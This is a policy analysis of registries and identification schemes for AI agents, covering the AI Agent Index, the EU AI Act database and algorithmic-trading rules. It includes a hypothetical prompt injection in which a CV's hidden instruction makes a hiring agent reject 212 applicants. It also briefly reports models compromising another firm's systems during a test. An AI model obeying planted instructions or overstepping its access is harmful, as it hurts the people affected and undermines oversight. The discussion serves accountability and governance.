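In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), a comment on Hadfield and Koh's work, University of Toronto economist Kevin Bryan agrees that the law must develop a way to attach agents to their owners. But he expects near-term regulatory choices to constrain experimentation while nobody can predict the best uses of agents. A farmer in 1885 might have foreseen electric light in the kitchen and a car for the trip to market, but the larger gains came from tractors and electric water pumps. Legislators who share this concern would have reason to start with a short registry entry that names the operator, and to avoid fixed categories of agent.

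### Wrongdoers

In a 2023 article, Hadfield and colleagues expect most compliance to come from people who mean no harm, but argue that a register is still useful because it exposes those who evade it to closer scrutiny. This is plausible for the largest models, since few companies can build one and a company missing from the register would stand out. It is much less plausible for agents, because thousands of hobbyists would fail to register out of ignorance, and a fraudster's unregistered agent would look just like theirs.

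The duty to check is a better answer because it stops unregistered agents without anyone having to judge their operators' motives. A fraudster could still register through a shell company or steal a registered agent's credentials, but either takes some effort and may leave evidence. That is an improvement on today, when agents need no registration. The duty would protect people less if they were careless about checking, and fraudsters would have good reason to target them.

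Experience with other registers is mixed. Sponsors of US clinical trials must report their results to a federal database, but the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2020 that almost 55 percent of a sample of trials had violated the requirements. Officials could impose penalties of thousands of dollars a day but had avoided doing so. A 2019 study by Colleen Honigsberg suggests that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Hadfield's scheme would rely less on officials than the trials database does, but someone would still have to penalise the hotels that didn't check.

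### A means of state control

Hadfield takes the idea that registers make society "legible" to the state from the political scientist James Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* is largely a warning about what governments do with that legibility. Hadfield and Koh mention that China's Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames for forced labour and conscription as well as taxes. China now has a register of algorithms that generate content or can influence public opinion. McKernon and colleagues describe its main purpose as managing AI's effect on public opinion and preventing social disruption.

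A register of agents could be more intrusive than a register of models, because people may use agents to shop, write and organise. A government with the power to shut down agents could use it against a campaign group's agent as easily as against a fraudster's.

McKernon and colleagues say that their model register is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and that stricter rules should follow only if the evidence shows a need. But they list licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off-switches among the policies a register could support. Hadfield goes further for agents. The 2026 paper would let the government revoke an agent's entry because of how its developer trained it, which would in effect make registration a licence. The paper compares this to professional registration, under which a lawyer or doctor can lose the right to practise.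 Professionals can usually contest that decision, but the paper doesn't describe a hearing or an appeal for an agent's operator.

Later in 2026, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu published a pseudonymous design that partly addresses this objection, since third parties would keep the records. But its checks are optional, and a government can't use a register to shut off agents if hotels are free to ignore it.

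### New York's register, and bills on agents

In the February 2026 paper, Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. New York has since opened one for large frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) by The Paypers, a payments news site. From January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

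New York's scheme is closer to Hadfield's 2023 proposal than to the later one, because it registers developers rather than agents. But it differs from the 2023 proposal, which asked for confidential details of each model and did not necessarily add other duties.

Other American proposals have focused on models too. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk situations, to register with an independent oversight body. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025, so one may require agents themselves to be registered, but no such bill has become prominent.

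## The AI Agent Index, a record compiled by outside researchers

Without a law like the one Hadfield proposes, anyone who wants a public record of AI agents has to compile it from what companies choose to publish. Academics from MIT, Stanford, Harvard and several other universities have done this twice. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 agents as they stood at the end of 2024. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers only 30 agents but in more depth, as of December 31, 2025.

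The researchers couldn't compel any company to answer, so the index shows roughly what a register would contain if disclosure stayed voluntary.

### How the researchers chose the agents

For the second edition, the researchers used AI search tools to find 95 candidates. They compared these with three existing lists and consulted two experts on Chinese products to check for any they had missed.

To count as an agent, a product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, handle vague instructions and change things in the outside world. It also had to be prominent, meaning that it drew at least 10,000 web searches, had 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or came from a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several groups of leading AI companies. Finally, members of the public without engineering skills had to be able to use it for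 general purposes.

Of the 30 agents that passed, 12 are chat assistants that can take actions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Another 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. The other five, including Perplexity's Comet, mainly operate a web browser or a whole device for the user. Most of the 30 are well-known products from large companies. One of the lists the researchers consulted had more than 600 entries.

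### How they filled in the fields

Each entry has 45 fields. They include the agent's name, price and website, the developer's legal name and place of incorporation, the underlying model, the actions the agent can take, when it needs the user's approval and how to stop it. Eight fields deal with safety, and four deal with the agent's conduct towards outsiders, including whether it tells people it is an AI and how websites can recognise it.

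Seven of the researchers divided the fields by subject and filled them in from company documentation, websites, demonstrations, published papers and terms of service. They opened accounts to look at some products but ran no experiments. A second researcher reviewed every field, and the team then used an OpenAI model to search for mistakes and checked its suggestions by hand. The researchers wrote "None" when they were confident that an agent lacked something and "None found" when they couldn't find any public information about it.

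On December 12, 2025, the researchers emailed the companies a draft and gave them until January 11 to correct it. Only 23 percent replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. Anyone can still send a correction through a form on the index's website.

### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues report how many of the 30 agents have each kind of public information:

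| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A reward scheme or procedure for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A reference to a general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| Stable labels and internet addresses by which websites can recognise the agent | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |
| A cryptographic signature on every web request | 1 |

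The researchers found no information on outside testing for 23 agents and list three that have had it, leaving four unclear cases. Anthropic's Claude Code is one of them. Its entry cites an outside security benchmark, but the results appear in a document about the underlying model, Opus 4.5, rather than the agent.

Testing a model alone can miss dangers introduced when a developer adds tools, memory and permissions to make it an agent. Prompt injection, for example, can do more harm once the model can click and pay. According to *Further Details*, the AI Agent Index's page on its methods, developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy.

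Websites have even less information about agents. The "label" in the table is a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program making a request. Any program can copy it, so a website also needs to know which internet addresses the real agent uses. Seven agents have both. Six agents use the same label as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like human visitors to a website. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, which lets a website check them against a key that OpenAI publishes.

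### Why the two editions are hard to compare

The share of agents with public results from internal safety tests rose from 7.5 percent in the first edition to 17 percent in the second, but the two editions covered different populations. The first included 18 academic projects among its 67 agents, and most of the agents with formal, publicly reported safety tests came from a few large companies. The second selected for large companies, so the share would probably have risen even if no developer had published anything new.

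The questions changed too. Only nine fields are the same in both editions, while 16 were modified and 16 are new. For example, the second edition has a field for safety incidents, which the first left out. Measuring progress between editions would require asking the same questions about the same agents.

Companies' response rate fell from 36 to 23 percent. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of the academic groups, which had been quick to reply, so it does not show that companies have become more secretive.

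In both editions, developers shared more information about how to use their agents than about how safe the agents are. In the first edition, 70 percent of agents had public documentation and 49 percent had public code, but only 9 percent had public information on external safety evaluations.

### What an empty field means

In the second edition, 227 of the 1,350 fields are empty, or 17 percent. Fields that are almost impossible to leave blank, such as the agent's name, lower that average. Among the safety fields, 135 of 240 are empty, or 56 percent, compared with about 8 percent of all the others. Platforms for building business agents have the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66 percent, followed by browser agents at 60 percent and chat assistants at 44 percent.

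The 56 percent figure needs careful interpretation, because two of the eight safety fields are odd ones to include. One records known incidents. The researchers found incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, so up to 22 of the blanks may just mean that nobody has reported a problem. The other records scores on capability tests, which are missing for 21 agents and are a weak indicator of safety. Still, at least half of the entries in the other six fields are empty.

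A blank under safety tests could mean that the developer ran no tests, ran some and kept the results private, or published results that the researchers missed.

The researchers worked hard to rule out the last possibility, but the totals have still changed. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement of the second edition, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, listed 198 empty fields and known incidents or concerns for five agents. The revised paper lists 227 and eight, for the same 30 agents as of the same date. The researchers also read only English and Mandarin sources. So few companies commented on the draft that the silence of the rest is weak evidence that it was right. A company with published test results could easily have corrected the draft, but the email may never have reached anyone who knew about them.

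Some blanks result from the index's own rules. A developer that tests its model thoroughly, but not the agent built on it, can get a blank for safety evaluations. The ban on experiments matters most for the fields on identification. Staufer and colleagues write that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, but they base this on finding no documented practice of disclosure for 21 of the 30. Some of those 21 may disclose it anyway, which a researcher could check by sending each agent to a test website and recording what it sends.

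Other evidence in an index entry can clarify what a blank field means. AI Agent Index's *Comet*, the entry for Perplexity's browser, lists "None found" for technical identification, but adds that the browser's requests appear to come from the user's home internet address and that outsiders report the same label as Chrome's. A website therefore probably can't recognise Comet from its address or its label.

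Secrecy and ignorance are harder to tell apart, even for developers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers ran a security test with too few safeguards, and their models compromised another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had not come to light before. An empty incident field therefore doesn't show that a company has had no incidents, since the company may be hiding them or may not have looked for them.

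The blank fields are good evidence of what the public gets from voluntary disclosure, though poor evidence of what developers do. A hotel that wants to know whether an agent is safe can't use a test that the developer never ran or whose results were never published. A busy hotel manager is also unlikely to find a document that seven specialists couldn't. A legal register could at least force developers to write "none" instead of leaving a field blank, and the European Union has chosen compulsory fields for its database of high-risk AI systems.

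Filled fields average 14 words and often repeat the company's own claims. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tested the security of its Breeze agents, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. Casper and colleagues worried that companies might game the index by disclosing just enough to fill the fields, which is partly why they did not turn it into a scorecard. They suggested that regulators or standards bodies could run such an index and connect it to the model registries that McKernon and colleagues propose. An official body could ask for evidence, which academics working from public web pages can't do.

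### Looking up the booking agent

If the hotel with 36 empty rooms searched the index for the travel company's booking agent, it would find nothing. The index excludes specialised agents, and this one does only one job. The travel company is also far too small and obscure to pass the prominence test.

The hotel might find in the index a product used to build the booking agent. If the travel company had used HubSpot's platform, the entry would give HubSpot's legal name and where it is incorporated. But many businesses build agents on the same platform, and the index does not list them. Such platforms also generally leave it to their business customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The hotel would therefore depend on the travel company it is trying to find.

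Adding more agents to the index would not solve this, because each entry describes a product and the hotel needs to identify one customer's session on one afternoon. The first edition put all versions and configurations of an agent under one entry.

The first edition came slightly closer, with a field for whether the developer had know-your-customer measures or other restrictions on who could use the agent. From a "yes", the hotel could have inferred that somebody probably knew who the operator was, but it could not have learned the operator's identity. The second edition has no separate field for this.

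The hotel would do better if the booking had come from ChatGPT Agent, the one indexed product that signs its requests, but the help would come from the signature rather than the index, and the signature would not identify the user. In the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft standard for such signatures, the identifier is the web address where the agent publishes its keys. The draft defines the user separately, as whoever initiates requests through the agent. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, a listing by a company that handles traffic for many websites, names OpenAI as the operator but classes access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control the agent. The hotel would know to write to OpenAI, and OpenAI would have to work out which of its users had asked for the rooms.

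With most other agents, the hotel may not even learn which product to look up. *Incident Investigations*, Transluce's series of reports on AI agents' activity on the public internet, includes an October 2026 case in which a possible agent searched five archives of historical newspapers. The investigators could describe the searches but listed both the model and the operator as unknown.

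## The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems

The AI Agent Index could only ask companies for information. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to enter some of the same information in a public database before they release certain AI systems. The database is not yet operating. Many agents will probably never appear in it, because the Act classifies AI systems by their purpose rather than by how freely they can act.

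Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, or intended for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Only the Annex III group belongs in the database. When the European Commission drafted the law, it estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act.

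The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the "provider" (roughly the developer) and whoever uses it in their work the "deployer" (roughly the operator). The travel company in the hotel example would be both, but booking rooms is not on the list, so the company would have nothing to register.

### Who registers, and when

*Article 49*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider to register itself and its system before putting the system on the market or into service. Public authorities must also register their use of a listed system before they begin using it, but private companies do not have to. If a city council and a supermarket both used the same software to screen job applicants, only the council would have to appear in the database as a user.

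Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example if the system only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. The provider still has to register the system and say which exemption it relies on.

AI that helps to run roads, digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity goes into national registers instead.

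According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database, providers would have to prove their identity before adding a system, though the documents they need vary between countries. This identity check is an advantage over a directory in which companies describe themselves, but providers still write their own entries. The Commission's edition of *Article 71* makes the Commission responsible for running the database but does not require it to check each entry for accuracy. National authorities supervise providers separately.

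### Entries the public cannot see

Anyone will be able to search most of the database. Under Article 71, the information should be machine-readable, so researchers could download and analyse it. The main exception is entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Entries for systems being tested in real-world conditions are also closed to the public unless the provider agrees to publish them.

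The secure entries are secret and also shorter than the public ones. They leave out the description of the system's data and logic, the declaration that it meets the Act's requirements, and the instructions for use. A police force that registers its use of a system does not have to include summaries of its impact assessments. If a provider has decided that a policing system is exempt, the secure entry omits which exemption the provider relied on. An official would have to request the provider's assessment to find out.

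There are good reasons to hide some details of police systems from the people they are meant to catch, but these don't explain why the regulators' own version of the database should contain less. The public also can't look up the systems that can do some of the most serious harm to people's rights.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had proposed ending registration for systems that providers judge to be exempt. Industry welcomed the idea and civil society groups saw a loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. When Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that they had kept the duty to register these systems.

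The critics had a strong case, because a provider could judge its own product harmless without leaving a public record. Authorities can demand the assessment behind an exemption, but without an entry in the database they might never learn that the system existed.

The final law shortens the entry for an exempt system by deleting the fields for a short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption and for the countries where the system was available. The public will still see which exemption a provider claims, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

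The Omnibus postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 49, which requires registration, is in the fifth section, which kept its original date. Henning (2026), in the Euractiv report *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, pointed out that companies might therefore still have had to register from August 2026.

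This is probably not what the legislators intended. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, so until December 2027 it is hard to say what a provider would be registering. The Commission's general FAQ says the obligations for Annex III systems start in December 2027, and it lists registration as one of a provider's obligations. But an FAQ can't amend a regulation, and a cautious provider could reasonably want a clearer answer.

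In practice, the provider would have nowhere to register. Henning reported that the Commission had postponed the database to the second half of 2027. A trial version is online. Its front page, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, is labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", but also describes the site as the official database.

The European Commission's *High-risk AI systems*, the trial site's main list, has 23 entries. One gives its input data as "TESTING DATA" and another as "ABC", and a medical diagnosis tool is listed under employment. The Commission's *Deployments*, a list of public bodies using these systems, has 22 entries. They include deployers called "Demo Deployer" and "six-seven", and a German police force using a chatbot that its provider has recalled. The entries on both lists are almost certainly test records, so they are not reliable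 evidence of which systems European authorities use, and the rate of compliance with the EU's registration duty is still unknown.

Some systems may stay out of the database even after it opens. The Act will apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. According to the Omnibus, selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model. An MEP quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* warned that this gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early.

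How long agents keep the exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change. A hiring agent released in November 2027 might run on a different language model by the following spring, with new tools and wider permissions. If such updates count, few agents will stay exempt for long. Otherwise, the database could lack some of the most widely used products for years.

### An entry for a hiring agent

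Suppose a Belgian company called Kestrel sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks them and emails the candidates. A chain of garden centres uses it to fill a vacancy and receives 213 applications. One applicant has hidden an instruction in their CV telling the agent to reject everyone else. The agent follows the instruction, and 212 people receive an email saying the job has been filled.

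Recruitment is a listed use, so Kestrel has to register. It probably couldn't claim an exemption on the grounds that a manager makes the final choice. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's blog post on the Commission's draft guidelines, notes that a provider can't escape the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. The exemptions are also meant to be read narrowly.

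The required fields come from *Annex VIII*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act. Kestrel's entry might look like this:

| Field | Kestrel's entry | Use in tracing the 212 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name, address and contact details | Kestrel, an office in Ghent, a telephone number | High, for anyone who knows which product sent the emails |
| Trade name and a reference that identifies the system | Kestrel Shortlist, KS-3 | High, if the emails mention either |
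| Intended purpose | Ranks job applications and writes to candidates | Low, though it shows that sending emails was part of the job |
| Data used and operating logic | CVs and cover letters; a language model scores them against the employer's criteria | Low, though it hints at how a CV could mislead the agent |
| Status | On the market | Low |
| Countries | Belgium, the Netherlands | Low |
| Outside body's certificate | Not applicable | None |
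| Declaration of conformity | A copy of Kestrel's statement that the system meets the Act's rules | Low |
| Instructions for use | A manual for employers | Some, since it may say what the employer should have checked |

The rejected applicants know more than the hotel does, because they know who the employer is. They don't know that an agent wrote the email, or whose agent it was. They can't find this out from the database, because the company that runs the garden centres is private and has no entry. An applicant could search for hiring systems sold in Belgium and get a list of possible products, but couldn't tell which one the company used.

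If a city council were hiring, the search would work. The council's entry would give its name and address, name the person who submitted the entry, and summarise the council's assessments of how the system might affect people's rights and personal data. It would also link to Kestrel's entry, so an applicant could get from the council to the provider in two clicks. This link, which exists only for the public sector, is the most useful one in the design for tracing an action.

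Neither entry would show what happened on the night of the emails. The database has no field for an instance, so it can't distinguish the garden centres' copy of the agent from the copies other employers were running. It also has no fields for the underlying model, the agent's permissions or the tools it can use. It holds no key that a recipient could use to check that a message came from Kestrel's product. The field for an "unambiguous reference" could connect an email to an entry, but the registration rules don't require the agent to include the reference in its messages.

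Other parts of the Act fill some of these gaps. The provider must put its contact details on the system and keep the logs that the system generates automatically, according to an earlier version of the European Commission's FAQ. The employer who buys the software will see the contact details, but the people the software writes to may not. An investigator would probably find a record of the agent reading the planted instruction in the logs. So in this case the entry is mainly useful for telling a regulator which company to ask for the logs, after someone else has identified the product.

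The database is better suited to questions about products. A journalist could count the hiring systems on sale in the Netherlands, or see which ones their providers claim are exempt. If Kestrel recalled its agent because of a fault, it would have to change the status in its entry to "recalled", and every employer could see the change.

### Why a general-purpose agent may be missing

Instead of buying a hiring product, a manager at the garden centres could connect a general-purpose assistant to the company's inbox and ask it to rank the 213 applicants. The applicants would face the same risk, but whether anyone had to register the assistant would depend mainly on how its provider had described it.

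The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* explains that the definitions of AI systems and models are broad enough to cover them, and that the high-risk rules apply if an agent meets the usual test. That test depends on "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

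The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this test fairly strictly to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the listed uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use such as sorting CVs in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements show the assistant doing it. On this reading, many general assistants would be high-risk, and their providers would have to register them.

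A provider can avoid this by clearly excluding hiring and the other listed uses in all of its materials. The assistant then stays out of the database, though it can still rank applicants just as well. The garden centres may then take on the provider's duties, because the Act transfers them to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Under a literal reading of the Act, the manager's request could oblige the chain to prepare a declaration of conformity and register as a provider before using the assistant on any CVs. Very few managers would know this. The Commission is preparing separate guidance on when these duties pass from one company to another.

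The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives more weight to the user, who in its view decides what a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot is for and therefore sets its intended purpose. This view fits how people use assistants, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that refers to the provider's intentions. It would also move the duty to register from a few large companies to a vast number of users.

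A policy brief by CERNAI (2026), at the University of Pavia, argues that better drafting alone would not resolve the difficulty, because an agent is valuable for doing whatever the user needs. Its provider could state the purpose as "helping users", but nobody can assess the risks of a purpose that broad, and anything more specific would misdescribe the product. The same problem would weaken the database even if every general assistant were in it. The rejected applicants would learn nothing about hiring from an entry for "helping users", which would look the same whether ten employers or ten thousand were using the assistant to screen CVs.

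Another problem is that providers register before launch, but an agent's job can change at any time. The Agentic AI Foundation's guidance, *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. It advises teams to review an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, data, tools or affected users. A software team can do that when it plans a new feature, but it is much harder when the change is one sentence typed by a user or a step the agent chose for itself.

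Elsewhere, the Act allows the Commission to consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses "systemic risk", a category with extra safety duties for the developer. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that inspect high-risk systems. Neither provision creates a register of agents. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

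The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it. It could add new kinds of work that people give to agents, but this would not cover an agent that causes harm while doing unlisted work. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its foreseeable misuse, and reserving 36 surplus rooms is not a booking agent's intended purpose.

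## Trading algorithms that must be registered in India and tagged in Europe

The EU's database of high-risk AI also leaves out software that trades shares, because trading is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Financial regulators have their own rules for this software. Since January 2018, European investment firms have had to report which algorithm made a trading decision, and India has since introduced registration for algorithms that small investors use.

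In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. Most of these programs are much simpler than AI agents, but they raise the same question of who is responsible when software acts too fast for people to follow.

### India's rules for small investors

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) set out its rules for algorithmic trading by retail investors in a circular of February 4, 2025. These investors reach an exchange only through a broker, so the broker registers the algorithm with the exchange. A company that sells algorithms must also get onto the exchange's approved list. SEBI treats the broker as the principal and the seller as its agent, so an investor with a complaint knows to take it to the broker.

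The exchange gives each registered algorithm an identifier, and every order from that algorithm includes it. If the algorithm causes problems, the exchange can find its orders and use a "kill switch" on that identifier, while the broker's other customers keep trading.

Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send more than ten orders per second to any one exchange. SEBI left this threshold to the industry, and the exchanges set it in their standards of May 2025. Orders from slower programs carry a generic label, which shows that software sent them but not which software. The broker also ties each customer's connection to a fixed internet address.

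SEBI sorts algorithms by whether users can see how they work. A "white box" algorithm has disclosed logic that a user could reproduce, such as a rule that buys 100 shares whenever the price falls by 2 percent. The provider of a "black box" algorithm, whose logic is hidden, must register as a research analyst, a regulated profession in India, and keep a research report on each algorithm. If the provider changes the logic, it has to register the algorithm again.

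SEBI postponed the start of the rules from August 1, 2025 to October 1, then set a series of deadlines for brokers, ending with full application on April 1, 2026. Brokers that missed the earlier deadlines were to stop taking new retail customers for this kind of trading from January 5, 2026. The two postponements suggest that even regulated firms with technical staff found the work harder than SEBI had expected.

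Most AI agents would be black boxes under this scheme, since nobody can reproduce a language model's reasoning from a list of rules. Registering again after each change would be a heavy burden for a travel company whose supplier updates the model every few weeks. The speed threshold would be a much lighter burden, but it measures load on an exchange better than harm. A program that places one ruinous order a day would be well below the threshold, and so would an agent that reserves 40 hotel rooms in a single request.

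### Europe's notifications and algorithm codes

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, requires any investment firm that trades by algorithm, at any speed, to notify its home regulator and the regulator of each venue where it does so as a member (EUR-Lex, 2025). The home regulator can ask at any time for a description of the firm's strategies, limits, controls and tests.

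These firms must notify regulators but do not need a licence for each algorithm, though most already hold a licence to provide investment services. Europe has no single notification form. FIA, a trade association for the derivatives industry, lists the separate procedures of 17 national authorities.

The duty covers almost every professional trader. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception nowadays. A firm can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order, because the algorithm has still chosen the price or the quantity. Software that only suggests an investment to a human is exempt if the human also decides how to carry it out. A similar rule for AI agents would cover a shopping agent that asks its user to confirm the purchase.

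The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016) requires a firm's report on each transaction to identify the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell, and the one that determined how to execute the order. The firm chooses the identifying code for each algorithm. It must use a different code for each set of software or trading strategy, apply it consistently, and never reassign it.

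In India the exchange issues the identifiers, so it has a list of registered algorithms. A European regulator that sees a code in a report can identify the firm, but usually has to ask it what the code stands for.

Firms also disagree about what counts as one algorithmic strategy. ESMA warns that some may treat trading across many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others may claim to have thousands. Either makes it hard for supervisors to trace bad behaviour to the software responsible. ESMA therefore defines a strategy by its objective and observable behaviour, and requires that firms can test each one separately. The same approach could help with AI agents, whose copies and sub-agents are hard to count, though a general assistant has no single objective to test.

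Updates are another shared difficulty. ESMA advises firms to consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component and warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

### One order, from algorithm to regulator

Suppose an Amsterdam firm called Halyard trades on an exchange in Paris. One algorithm, BUY-07, decides what to buy. Another, SLICE-12, divides large purchases into small orders to avoid moving the price. Halyard has notified the Dutch and French regulators.

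The exchange has also checked Halyard. Under the EU's rules for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, an exchange must assess a firm before admitting it as a member and review its members every year. Members must test that a new algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems. They must also certify that they have tested it to avoid disorderly trading, and explain how they tested it.

BUY-07 decides to buy 12,000 shares in a brewer, and SLICE-12 starts sending orders for 300 shares each. Each order carries information that lets the exchange identify the algorithm and the person responsible for initiating the order. The exchange automatically rejects any order that is too large or outside the permitted price range. If the market is anonymous, the seller learns nothing about Halyard or its software.

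Halyard then reports the trades to the Dutch regulator, which can pass the reports to the French one. Each report includes Halyard's legal entity identifier (a standard code for a company) and lists BUY-07 as the source of the decision and SLICE-12 as the source of the execution.

Suppose a fault means SLICE-12 fails to record its completed orders, so it keeps buying when it should stop after 40 orders. Each order is small enough to pass a limit on order size, so ESMA expects firms to also check the running total against the original order. That check would stop SLICE-12 at 12,000 shares.

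If Halyard's own check fails, the exchange can still step in. It limits how many orders a member can send per second, and its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. It can suspend Halyard's access and then cancel its unfilled orders. Completed purchases are harder to undo because exchanges cancel trades only in exceptional cases.

| Party | What it records | How it can stop SLICE-12 |
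|---|---|---|
| Halyard | The algorithm behind each decision; tests; changes to the software | Block or cancel its own orders |
| The exchange | Every order, with the algorithm and the person responsible | Reject orders, slow them down, cancel them or suspend Halyard |
| The regulators | Halyard's notification and its transaction reports; order data on request | Ask the exchange to suspend Halyard |

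To find the cause, the French regulator can ask the exchange for its order data, which leads to SLICE-12. The Dutch regulator can then ask Halyard for details of the software and its tests. *General Organisational Requirements*, a chapter of the EU's rules for trading firms, requires Halyard to record each material change to the software, when it was made, and who made and approved it, so the investigators can trace a bad trade to the person who approved the faulty change.

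The trail depends on Halyard's honesty. When a person and an algorithm both help execute an order, the firm names only the one it considers primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. A firm could write criteria that would usually lead it to name the software.

### Compliance, cost and enforcement

One instructive enforcement case began on May 2, 2022, when a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but, through a typing error, created one worth $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges, and some share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

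The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of large financial firms, explains how this got past the controls. The trader's system produced 711 alerts in one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 lines. The trader could dismiss any that were only warnings without reading them. The desk had an absolute limit on the total value of a basket in New York but not in London. A team covering for absent colleagues failed to react to 284 further alerts. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes.

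The two UK regulators fined the firm nearly £62 million in total. In the same month as the PRA's fine, the German regulator BaFin fined Citigroup's German securities firm almost €13 million because its algorithmic trading lacked effective limits and controls.

This case offers little evidence about algorithm codes, because everyone knew whose order it was. It is better evidence that identification doesn't prevent accidents. Citigroup was a known, licensed and closely supervised firm, and the PRA had repeatedly criticised its trading controls. A limit on the order's total value would have done more to prevent the accident than any label.

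ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls in 2024 and found that most firms had built them into their trading, but that practices varied and were not always robust. In a 2025 review, the FCA found improved self-assessments but also outdated policies, poor documentation and inconsistent oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025).

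Transaction reports can be wrong. The FCA fined Sigma Broking more than £1 million for failures in its reports, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the broker had already faced action for similar breaches. A registry of AI agents would need similar policing, probably of many more operators with much less experience of regulation.

The cost of reporting also worries the regulators who rely on it. In its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), ESMA dropped planned changes to the rules on transaction reports and order data. It concluded that the main burden came from separate, poorly connected reporting systems, and started a broader review. Governments considering registers of AI agents could learn from this and agree on a common format before each builds its own.

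### Why the open web is harder

An exchange can enforce these rules because it knows its members and sees every order they send it. A hotel's website normally takes bookings from strangers and receives only the requests sent to that hotel.

This matters particularly for a threshold based on speed. An exchange can count a trader's orders each second, but if a travel agent's software sends one request to each of 1,000 hotels in the same second, each hotel sees only one request. Someone would need a common identifier to combine the hotels' records and find the true rate. The operator could count its own agent's requests, but the threshold would then rely on the party it is meant to constrain.

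Financial trading is also spread across many venues. The EU has more than 300, though the ten largest handle about 75 percent of trading, according to the law firm Arendt. Regulators can combine data from different venues because firms must file transaction reports in a standard format. Nobody collects equivalent reports on what agents do across the web.

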